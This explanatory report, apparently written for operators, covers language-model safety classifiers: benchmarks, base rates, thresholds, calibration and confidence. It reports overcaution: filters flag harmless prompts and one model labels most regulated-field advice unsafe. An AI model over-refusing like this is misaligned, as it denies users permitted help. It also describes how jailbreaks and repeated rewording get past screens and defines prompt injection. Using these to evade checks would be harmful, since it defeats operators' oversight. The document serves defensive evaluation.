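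Stability also depends on the policy. With a second policy based on ASSEBench's own risk categories, GPT-5.4 mini went from the least to the most sensitive of the four models, with extra changes rising from 1.1% to 6.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 3.6% to 0.5%. An operator can't rely on a published stability score and has to repeat the test with the policy it plans to use.

### Safety filters and borderline prompts

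*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested safety filters with a benchmark called BELLS. It has 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, along with more than 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past safeguards. The paper compared filters on the market with general models, which received one plain instruction to answer 0 for benign or 1 for harmful, and no policy.

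The general models did better overall. GPT-4 flagged about 87% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones. NVIDIA's NeMo, a filter that ran on the older GPT-3.5, caught a similar share of plainly worded harmful prompts but also flagged 18.9% of the harmless ones. LLM Guard, which specialises in jailbreaks, caught almost no plainly worded harmful prompts. GPT-4 had some advantage because the researchers had used it to help label the data.

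Those results describe the market in early 2025, and dedicated filters have since caught up with general models on ordinary content moderation. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best dedicated filters and the best general models both detected 93% to 96% of harmful content, with similarly low false-positive rates, but the dedicated filters typically ran about five times as fast. General models still did better on jailbreaks, with a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets.

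Neither benchmark's headline figures include borderline content. Mariaccia and colleagues charted how often each system flagged borderline prompts but left these rates out of the overall score, because people disagree about what a filter should do with such prompts. Their examples include asking where to get a free copy of Adobe Photoshop and asking a chatbot how it feels about abortion. They suggest treating the flag rate on borderline prompts as a measure of how conservative a system is. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline prompts altogether, and two of the researchers approved every prompt in the set. Their figures of 93% to 96% therefore apply only to clear cases, and an operator should expect lower figures on a mixture of clear and ambiguous ones.

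Even among BELLS prompts that reviewers agreed were harmful, results varied widely by subject. All six general models caught every prompt about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but they caught only 3% to 30% of those in the "expert advice" category. With 30 prompts per category, these figures are rough, but the gap is too large to be chance. It probably arose because the instruction didn't mention expert advice. Most people would recognise a request for nerve gas as harmful without a policy, but they would need one to know that a chatbot shouldn't give certain kinds of advice.

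### Advice and overt violence

A May 2026 study by Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found the same contrast with newer models. They had GPT-4o Mini answer 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, hiring and visas, and 56 requests involving violence, self-harm or crime. Six models then judged whether each answer was safe.

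On the English answers about violence and crime, the six models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. On the English advice, alpha was −0.04, which is no better than chance. Raw agreement on the advice was still 74%, because most models called most answers safe.

Much of the disagreement was over the rule itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other models generally accepted it. The models also disagreed about the requests for advice. Llama 3.3 labeled 81% of them safe, whereas Gemma 3 labeled only 13% safe and most of the rest dual-use. Models don't all err in the same direction on ambiguous content, so replacing one with another could turn a permissive screen into a strict one even with the same prompt.

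The researchers also tested whether each model's labels were consistent by translating all the answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and rewriting each advice answer in ten ways. Command A, a model from Cohere, gave the same safety label across languages 98.7% of the time on advice, yet its alpha was only 0.09 because it used one label for nearly everything and the rare exceptions varied between languages. GPT-4o Mini gave all of the advice the same label in every language, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't help an operator tell safe advice from unsafe advice.

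Agreement across languages was higher on violence and crime, where alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. In one example of the inconsistency on advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the Hindi version of an answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labeled the English original safe although it lacked them too. In general, Gemini detected what an answer contained better than what it left out.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no reference labels, so their study measures consistency and not accuracy. Some of the rewrites may also have deserved a different label, because the instructions were to produce versions with stronger and weaker endorsements. For example, telling an employer that a candidate is certainly the right choice may be less safe than saying the candidate seems suitable. The translations are a cleaner test, though machine translation can also shift meaning.

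### How a few ambiguous inputs can cause half the errors

A model can score well overall and still do badly on ambiguous inputs. Suppose that 5% of inputs are ambiguous and a classifier labels 60% of them correctly, while it gets 98% of the rest right. For 100,000 inputs, the results would be:

| | Inputs | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95,000 | 98% | 1,900 |
| Ambiguous | 5,000 | 60% | 2,000 |
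| All | 100,000 | 96.1% | 3,900 |

Total accuracy is 96.1%, but the ambiguous 5% produce 51% of the errors.

The numbers in this example are invented, but those from PSEBench are close. Its uncertain cases also make up 5% of the total. GPT-5 had an overall accuracy of 90.2%, and the uncertain cases accounted for about 48% of its errors. They accounted for about 32% of the errors made by GPT-5.5, which was much better at recognising uncertainty.

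If a is the share of inputs that are ambiguous, the share of errors that come from them is

a × ambiguous error rate / (a × ambiguous error rate + (1 − a) × clear error rate)

At the error rates above, 40% on ambiguous inputs and 2% on clear ones, ambiguous inputs would cause 17% of all errors if they made up 1% of traffic, and 69% if they made up 10%. An operator therefore needs to know how common ambiguous inputs are before deciding how much to spend on them.

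Improving the model may not help much. If accuracy on clear inputs rose from 98% to 99%, total accuracy would rise only to about 97%, and the ambiguous inputs would then account for 68% of the remaining errors. If people disagree 60 to 40 on those inputs, 60% may already be the highest accuracy possible on them. To do better, the operator would have to obtain more facts, clarify the policy or change how it handles such cases.

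### From test results to live traffic

These studies can't show how accurate a single call will be on an operator's own traffic, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. The classifier in the example above would be 96.1% accurate in use, but it would score 98% on a test with only clear inputs, like the one in BELLS-O, and 79% on a test that was half ambiguous, like the ASSEBench sample that Weng and colleagues used. In PSEBench, the share of uncertain cases depends on how many gaps the researchers found in the rules and how many versions of each they generated, and it may be unrelated to the share in a real hospital.

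Nakamura and colleagues used random samples. Judging from how often pairs of researchers agreed, the researchers disagreed on about 19% of texts in the seven more reliable tasks and about 37% in the other seven. Political texts are a poor guide to chatbot traffic, but an operator could use the same method by having three people label a random sample of its own traffic under its own policy and counting how often they disagree.

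The scores on ambiguous items also depend on what the researchers counted as correct. Nakamura and colleagues used a third person's label, whereas Han and colleagues required the answer "uncertain". Mariaccia and colleagues set no right answer for borderline prompts. Each choice is reasonable, but a different one could reverse the ranking of models.

If Minnesota told hospitals to report an event whenever the rules were unclear, "reportable" would be the right answer to all 257 uncertain cases in PSEBench. With the models' answers unchanged, GPT-5's score on these cases would rise from 7.8% to 72.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's would fall from 65.4% to 23.7%. Models given the new rule would probably answer differently, but an operator still has to decide what should happen to uncertain cases before it can tell which model handles them better.

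## Where to set the threshold when harm is rare and misses are costly

When a call returns a score, the operator decides what happens to uncertain cases by choosing a threshold. The best threshold depends on how rare harm is in the service's traffic and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The operator can't learn either of these from a typical test set.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier screens each request with a single call, at 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%.

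Bayes' rule gives the precision for any mix of requests. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is prevalence (the share of all requests that are harmful), then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Precision is the share of requests that are both harmful and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged. Recall is 90% in every row below.

| Requests | Prevalence | False-positive rate | Precision |
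|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half test set | 50% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Live traffic | 0.01% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Live traffic | 0.01% | 0.05% | 15.3% |
| Live traffic | 0.01% | 0.009% | 50.0% |

The first two rows describe the same call at the same threshold. In live traffic, catching all 100 harmful requests would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, because nearly all flags are false alarms.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting an alarm without considering how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by attackers. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same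 false-positive rate, a detector that caught only 70% of attacks would still have 58% of its alarms be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit what such systems can do.

Rewriting the formula in terms of odds shows how selective a screen has to be:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this to tools that predict which US defendants will commit violence while awaiting trial. If 3% of them do, a tool has to flag future offenders at 32 times the rate of other defendants for half of its flags to be right. Published evidence puts this ratio at about 2 to 6 for current tools. The call in the chatbot example has a ratio of 90, which would be more than enough for the pretrial case, but with one harmful request in 10,000 it would need a ratio of 9,999.

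### How rare harm is

A prevalence of one in 10,000 is realistic for some kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the call in the example would have a precision of 4.3%.

Other estimates of prevalence are much higher. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical behaviour by other models, reports precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. At that prevalence, the example call's precision would be 89%. The 8% comes from estimates of malicious user requests, which the paper acknowledges are only a proxy for how often models misbehave. An operator who does not know their own prevalence can therefore learn little from a published precision figure.

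Measuring prevalence is difficult because the measuring instrument also makes errors. The example call flags 1.0089% of all requests, about 100 times the true share of harmful ones. An operator can correct for this:

prevalence = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

With the right values this gives 0.01%. But if the operator believes the false-positive rate is 0.99% when it is really 1%, the estimate doubles to 0.02%. Having people label a random sample avoids this problem but takes a lot of work, since on average only one request in 10,000 is harmful.

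### Comparing screens when harm is rare

A screen can have high accuracy and catch nothing, as in the invented example from the first section. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) gives a real example from research reviews, where language models pick out relevant papers. In one review, 172 of about 4,500 papers were relevant. The most accurate model in the paper's comparison, at 96.2%, found none of them.

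F1 can also mislead. Two other models in that comparison had the same F1 of 0.31, but one found 27% of the relevant papers and the other 48%. F1 also depends on the mix of cases, so a ranking of models on a balanced test may not hold in use. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 12 language models on spotting hallucinated references, meaning citations with invented or wrong details, using one call per reference. The last two columns of the table show the results recalculated for a setting where only 2% of references are hallucinated.

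| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 on the test | Precision at 2% | F1 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 89.3% | 10.4% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 78.3% | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 72.7% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 62.7% | 16.3% | 24.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged 70% of the genuine references, yet it had a higher F1 on the test than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrongly flagged 5%. About 54% of the test references were hallucinated, so a model that flagged every reference would have had an F1 of 70%. If only 2% of references were hallucinated, Gemini would have the best F1 of all 12 models. But it misses more than half of the hallucinations, so an operator able to check every flag might reasonably prefer Claude.

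A more useful comparison measures how much harm each classifier catches at a fixed false-positive rate that the service can tolerate, such as 0.1%. Prevalence doesn't affect the result, and the operator can expect roughly 1,000 false alarms per million requests. The threshold is also fairly easy to set when harm is rare, because nearly all requests are harmless. A threshold that flags 0.1% of all requests will therefore have a false-positive rate close to 0.1%.

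The fixed false-positive rate has to be realistically low. Chegini and colleagues argue that deployed classifiers often need rates below 1%. In that range, a model with better overall accuracy can have much worse recall, as theirs did when it reasoned before answering. Small test sets can't measure such low rates. The BELLS benchmark has 330 harmless prompts, and a filter that flagged none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.9%. At a true rate of 0.05%, even 10,000 harmless prompts would yield only about five false alarms.

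Precision-recall curves show the trade-off between precision and recall at each threshold, if the evaluator recalculates precision for the share of harmful texts in live use. The more common AUC, the area under a curve of recall against false-positive rate, equals the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Pollanen warns that the AUC doesn't show how often a flag is right. It can also hide poor recall at low false-positive rates. Suppose 1% of harmless texts score above every harmful text, and the rest score below them all. The AUC is 0.99, but recall is zero at any false-positive rate below 1%.

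### A threshold based on costs

A fixed false-positive rate makes screens comparable, but it doesn't tell the operator which rate to choose. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out a rule for choosing a threshold when the two errors have different costs. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. For simplicity, suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The operator should flag the message when

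(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, so the operator should flag even a message that is 98% likely to be harmless. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

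A threshold of 1% is different from a false-positive rate of 1%. The threshold applies to the probability that one message is harmful, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of all harmless messages that the screen flags. Confusing them can be expensive. With a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing 99, the chatbot example works out as follows:

| Screen | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
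|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 90% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 9,999 | 10 | 10,989 |
| 90% recall, 0.05% false-positive rate | 500 | 10 | 1,490 |

The screen with a 1% false-positive rate is worse than no screen, because on average only 0.9% of its flags are correct, just below the 1% that would justify flagging. It would be better than no screen only if a miss were more than 111 times as bad as a false alarm.

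### Where the cost rule breaks down

The rule works only if the score is a real probability, the operator knows the costs, the costs are the same for every message, and people don't change their messages to get past the screen. Safety screening rarely meets any of these conditions fully.

A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the messages that score 0.80 are harmful. But a score that is calibrated on a test set will be wrong in traffic with a different prevalence. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

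live odds = test odds × (live ratio of harmful to harmless / test ratio)

If a classifier call is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, a score of 0.99 means the odds are 99 to 1 that a message from that set is harmful. In traffic with one harmful message for every 9,999 harmless ones, the same score means odds of 99 to 9,999, a probability of just under 1%. An operator who wants to flag messages with at least a 1% chance of being harmful should therefore set the threshold on the raw score at about 0.99. A threshold of 0.01 would flag a huge number of harmless messages. This correction assumes that the harmful and harmless messages in live traffic each resemble their counterparts in the test set.

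Many models aren't calibrated even on the test set. Kim and colleagues measured the average gap between models' confidence and their accuracy, treating a gap below 0.05 as excellent and one above 0.2 as unreliable. The gap was 0.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.20 for GPT-5.4 and 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Elkan notes that some older classifiers rank cases well but give scores that are too extreme, and recommends testing to find the best threshold for them. Rescaling the scores can also help an operator choose the right threshold, but Pollanen proves that it can't improve the available combinations of recall and false-positive rate if it leaves the ranking unchanged.

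People often guess how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Madeyski and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on screening research literature and found ten that considered that one error might be worse than the other. One treated a miss as 30 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of about 3%. Another required 95% recall, and six stressed the danger of misses without proposing a way to account for it. Madeyski and colleagues suggest a default ratio of ten to one, which implies a threshold of about 9%. The ratio is even harder to estimate when the miss is a request for help with a weapon.

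An operator may not need to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The model that found 48% of the relevant papers had 35 fewer misses than the one that found 27%, but 199 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a miss is more than 199 / 35, or about 5.7, times as bad as a false alarm, so people who disagree about whether the ratio is 10 or 100 can still agree on the model.

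A single threshold is also wrong when the harm from a mistake varies between messages. In Elkan's banking example, refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. A safety screen should flag a possible request for nerve gas at a much lower probability than a possible request for pirated software. To do this, it needs either a separate call for each type of harm or one call that also returns the type.

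Finally, people adapt to detectors. Axelsson expected attacks on the detectors themselves to become more common as more sites installed them. A chatbot user whose request fails can reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 90% chance of detection, at least one of five attempts would get through 41% of the time, and at least one of ten would 65% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a skilled user learns from each refusal and a clumsy one may repeat the same mistake. Recall on a fixed test set measures how often the call catches a message, which can differ greatly from how often it stops a person. Lowering the threshold makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but an operator may gain more by reviewing the whole account after several flags.

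### Which cases a lower threshold changes

Lowering the threshold affects only messages that score between the old threshold and the new one. If the scores reflect how informed people would judge the messages, these are mostly ambiguous cases, because clearly harmful messages already scored above the old threshold and clearly harmless ones still score below the new one.

Lowering the threshold adds flags that are usually less likely to be correct than the existing ones. In the invented example from the first section, where 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 adds 15 correct flags and 135 false alarms. Only 10% of the new flags are correct, compared with 64% of the original ones. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. You can't tell whether it is worthwhile from overall precision, which falls from 64% to 35%.

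Madeyski and colleagues report results from two reviews for which ChatGPT-4 rated papers. Lowering the cut-off by one point on the rating scale added 2 relevant and 18 irrelevant papers in the first review, and 15 relevant and 41 irrelevant papers in the second. The lower cut-off makes sense in the first review only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, but in the second it makes sense if a miss is more than about 2.7 times as bad.

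A low threshold decides ambiguous cases without resolving the ambiguity. At 1%, the classifier flags a message whether its probability p of being harmful is 5% or 60%. This is reasonable when the text leaves out a fact, such as whether the sender owns the laptop, because p then has a clear meaning, the share of people sending this text who intend harm. It makes less sense when people disagree about what is harmful. If p is the share of readers who find a joke derogatory, a 1% threshold flags the joke even if only one reader in a hundred objects. If the doubt comes from a vague policy, rewriting the policy may remove it without adding false alarms.

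Lowering the threshold may not catch hard cases. If a single call gives a harmful message a score of 0.001, the classifier will miss it at any threshold an operator is likely to use.

### Precision within a single classifier

One overall precision figure can hide large differences between subjects. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a list of the ten most important risks in applications that use language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared that list with reports of real incidents. Three language models voted to assign each of 6,639 incidents to one of 20 categories, and the researchers estimated the precision of these assignments.

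Precision was 93% for both supply-chain problems and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. It was only 31% for exposure of a model's hidden instructions, which the models confused with prompt injection because attackers often do both. It was 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which store text as numbers so that software can search it by meaning. The models confused these weaknesses with data tampering.

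Lambros and Wilson attribute the differences in precision to how clearly each category's definition separates it from its neighbours. Rarity could in principle explain why precision was 93% for prompt injection and 13% for vector weaknesses, since precision falls as a category becomes rarer. But prompt injection was not especially common. After correcting for classifier errors, Lambros and Wilson ranked it twelfth of the 20 categories by number of incidents, though with a wide margin of error (fourth to eighteenth). If the classifier were equally selective in both categories, the odds of an incident being prompt injection would have to be about 89 times the odds of its being a vector weakness to produce that gap. This remains possible, because the study has no reliable estimate of how common vector weaknesses are.

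Rarity and unclear boundaries can also combine to lower precision. A category's false positives come mainly from cases that resemble it, so precision depends largely on how rare the category is compared with those cases. Suppose a classifier finds 9 of 10 vector weaknesses but also puts 60 of 200 data-tampering incidents in the same category. Its precision is 9 / 69, or 13%, however many unrelated incidents there are.

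These estimates are rough. They come from a vote of three models rather than a single call, and the reference labels for 1,200 incidents came from one researcher, who overruled the models on 553 of them. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the classifier could label an incident "out of scope", which affects how many irrelevant incidents ended up in each category.

A screen that only separates harmful from harmless can mistake a harmless subject for a harmful one that it closely resembles, such as pesticide chemistry for nerve-agent chemistry. Confusing two harmful categories doesn't matter for such a screen. An operator who measures precision separately for each subject can block automatically where flags are usually right and choose a milder response where they aren't.

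### How far to favour recall

The main argument for a low threshold is that people can often correct a false alarm but not a miss. A reviewer can clear a wrongly flagged message, and a blocked user can rephrase or appeal. Madeyski and colleagues argue similarly that an irrelevant paper that a model accepts only wastes time at the next stage, while a relevant one it rejects may be lost for good. OpenAI also accepts some false positives to get useful recall when it looks for conversations about mental health emergencies. The argument is strongest when a flag has mild consequences, such as a more careful answer or the number of a crisis line.

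If reviewers spend two minutes on each flag, the 10,089 flags in the chatbot example would take 336 hours to check, or 3.7 hours for every harmful request found. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the review time would fall to 13 minutes per harmful request found. When the service blocks flagged messages automatically, false positives burden users instead of reviewers. Chegini and colleagues warn that flagging 10% of harmless requests would make the service worse for millions of people and could drive them away.

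Too many false alarms can also reduce the number of harmful messages that reviewers catch. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms if half of them were false, even when there were few enough to investigate. He based this judgment on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, as nobody had run the experiment in computer security. If the same is true of content reviewers, a screen with lower recall could catch more harm. Suppose a call flags 95% of harmful messages, but frequent false alarms have made reviewers less attentive and they recognise only 60% of those. Together they catch 57%. If a stricter call flags only 80% but reviewers recognise 90% of those, together they catch 72%.

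*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes policies of waiting before responding. Waiting can help because several flags on one account are stronger evidence than one. Suppose one account in 10,000 is harmful, and the call flags 90% of the messages from harmful accounts and 1% of those from others. After one flag, the chance that the account is harmful is 0.9%. After flags on two messages in a row, it is 45% if the errors are independent. They often won't be, since a virologist doing ordinary work could trigger the same false alarm every day. Waiting is also a poor choice for the most dangerous requests, where a single answer may do the damage.

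## Whether a call's confidence picks out the cases it gets wrong

An operator that can't check every label might check only those the model was unsure about. This works if the model is less confident when it is wrong. That is usually true in tests, but some models make many of their errors with near-total confidence, and reasoning before giving the label can make this worse. Confidence is less reliable for finding cases people would dispute than for finding errors.

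Confidence here means the probability that a call assigns to its own label. With a threshold of 0.5, a call that scores a message 0.80 flags it with 80% confidence, and a call that scores a message 0.08 lets it through with 92% confidence.

### Calibration and error ranking

An operator may want calibration, which means that labels given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Or the operator may only want error ranking, which means that wrong labels get lower confidence than right ones, so that the operator knows which to check. A classifier can be good at either one without the other.

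Suppose two classifiers each label 100 messages and get 80 right. One gives 80% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 20 wrong labels. The other gives 99% confidence for its right labels and 97% for its wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but a reviewer who checked its 20 least confident labels would find every error.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator groups labels into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

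ECE = sum over bins of (share of labels in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

If 60 labels have an average confidence of 95% but are right 80% of the time, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 65% but are right 60% of the time, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

To measure how well confidence ranks errors, the evaluator sorts the labels by confidence, sets aside the least confident ones and calculates the error rate on the rest. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate, called risk, against coverage, the share of labels that remain. Risk falls quickly as coverage shrinks if confidence ranks errors well, and stays flat if setting labels aside by confidence is no better than doing so at random.

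Temperature scaling is a simple repair for overconfidence. It converts each score to log odds, divides by a constant T (the temperature), and converts the result back:

z = log(score / (1 − score))

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

The operator chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 5, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.80, 0.99 becomes 0.71 and 0.90 becomes 0.61.

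Temperature scaling with T above 1 moves the scores closer to 0.5 but keeps both the scores and the confidences in the same order. It can therefore greatly reduce ECE, but it leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. It also leaves every label unchanged if the threshold is 0.5, since a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. An operator using another threshold has to convert it in the same way to keep the same labels, so with T = 5 a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.61.

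### Comparing classifiers on the same items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both properties on about 1,400 items from seven public safety test sets, with roughly 200 items from each set, about half of them harmful. The items included jailbreaks, toxic dialogue, statements about social groups, everyday moral judgments, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Six general models with 7 to 32 billion parameters chose between A (flag) and B (don't flag), and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also calculated confidence from the token probabilities of A and B, and the table uses these calculated values. Its last column can be calculated from the two before it.

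| Model | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | ECE | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half | Share of errors in least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
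| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

All six models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. Confidence still helped to find errors. Setting aside the least confident half of the items cut the average error rate from 26% to 15%, so that half contained about 71% of the errors, whereas a random half would be expected to contain 50%. Few operators could review half of their traffic, however, and setting aside only the least confident fifth cut the average error rate to 21%.

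Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo had almost the same expected calibration error (ECE), but OLMo made more than five times as many errors among the labels each model was most confident about, a difference an operator would miss by comparing only their calibration.

The models also erred in opposite directions. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. The overall ECE doesn't show this either. Llama's ECE was 0.03 on harmful items, because it correctly flagged nearly all of them with high confidence, but 0.73 on harmless items. OLMo was well calibrated on harmless items (0.06) and much worse on harmful ones (0.31), so its confidence is less reliable on the items where a miss would do damage.

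Some of OLMo's apparent leniency came from a bias toward answering B. On the moral judgments, it originally flagged 3% of harmless items and missed 80% of harmful ones. When Hu swapped the letters so that B meant "flag", it flagged 73% of harmless items and missed only 2% of harmful ones. Across four models and three test sets, the swap changed which type of error was more common in 4 of 12 cases. Token probabilities can reflect a bias toward a letter as well as the model's classification of the text. Swapping the letters on a small sample is an easy check for this bias.

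Temperature scaling worked as expected. Hu fitted T on half of the items and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and they cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. ECE fell to between 0.035 and 0.051 for five models, but only to 0.118 for Llama. Llama's scores were too high, particularly on harmless items, and a single temperature can't correct that because it moves scores towards or away from 0.5 and can't shift them all downwards.

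In live traffic, where far less than half of the content is harmful, the operator would still need Elkan's correction for prevalence.

### Dedicated classifiers

Hu ran four dedicated safety classifiers on six of the seven test sets, leaving out the moral judgments because such classifiers aren't meant for them. All four had fewer false positives and a lower ECE than the general models' averages of 33% and 0.205.

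| Classifier | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | ECE | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
| General models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |

Average risk is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, or the area under the risk-coverage curve. It depends on overall accuracy as well as error ranking, so it doesn't isolate ranking quality. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with some of the test items.

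ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, and its policy covers only four types of harm. A classifier can correctly assign high confidence that a text breaks none of the rules in its policy, even when the text breaks one of the operator's rules. Its confidence won't reveal this mistake, because it applies only to the classifier's own policy. Before using confidence to find misses, an operator should check that the classifier's policy matches its own.

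A strong classifier can also make confident errors within its own field. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often safety classifiers were wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe content well but had a high rate of such errors and a high expected calibration error (ECE). LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own classifier, had the lowest average ECE (0.0875) and few confident errors. A reviewer who checked only uncertain labels would miss errors made with more than 90% confidence.

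### How reasoning makes errors look certain

Chegini and colleagues had their fine-tuned Llama model reason before each label. This raised its accuracy but made its remaining errors harder to separate from its correct labels, which lowered recall at strict thresholds. The table gives the model's averages across nine safety test sets.

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
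| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at a 3% false-positive rate | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Without reasoning, many of the model's scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and its errors often had moderate confidence. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for wrong labels.

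Suppose a screen may wrongly flag at most 10 of every 1,000 harmless messages. At the default threshold, it wrongly flags 100 without reasoning and 50 with reasoning. Without reasoning, the scores of those 100 messages are spread between 0.5 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 removes nearly all of them and still catches any harmful message that scores higher. But if all 50 messages wrongly flagged with reasoning score 0.99, the operator has to raise the threshold above 0.99 to exclude them, and the screen then misses most of the harmful messages because they score no higher than that.

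Chegini and colleagues traced how this happens by cutting off the reasoning after each token and asking for the label at that point, as in the earlier 9%-to-99% example. They averaged many of these traces for harmless inputs that a model ended up flagging, and found that the probability of a flag rose steadily in several models, in both safety screening and hallucination detection. Some rise was inevitable because they chose only inputs that ended up flagged. It is more telling that the probabilities ended close to 100% instead of settling at 60% or 70%.

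Reasoning also corrected many errors. In one comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. With reasoning, it passed 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others, which left 453 false positives. This helps an operator who uses a threshold of 0.5, but one who wanted to remove most of the remaining false positives by raising the threshold would have difficulty.

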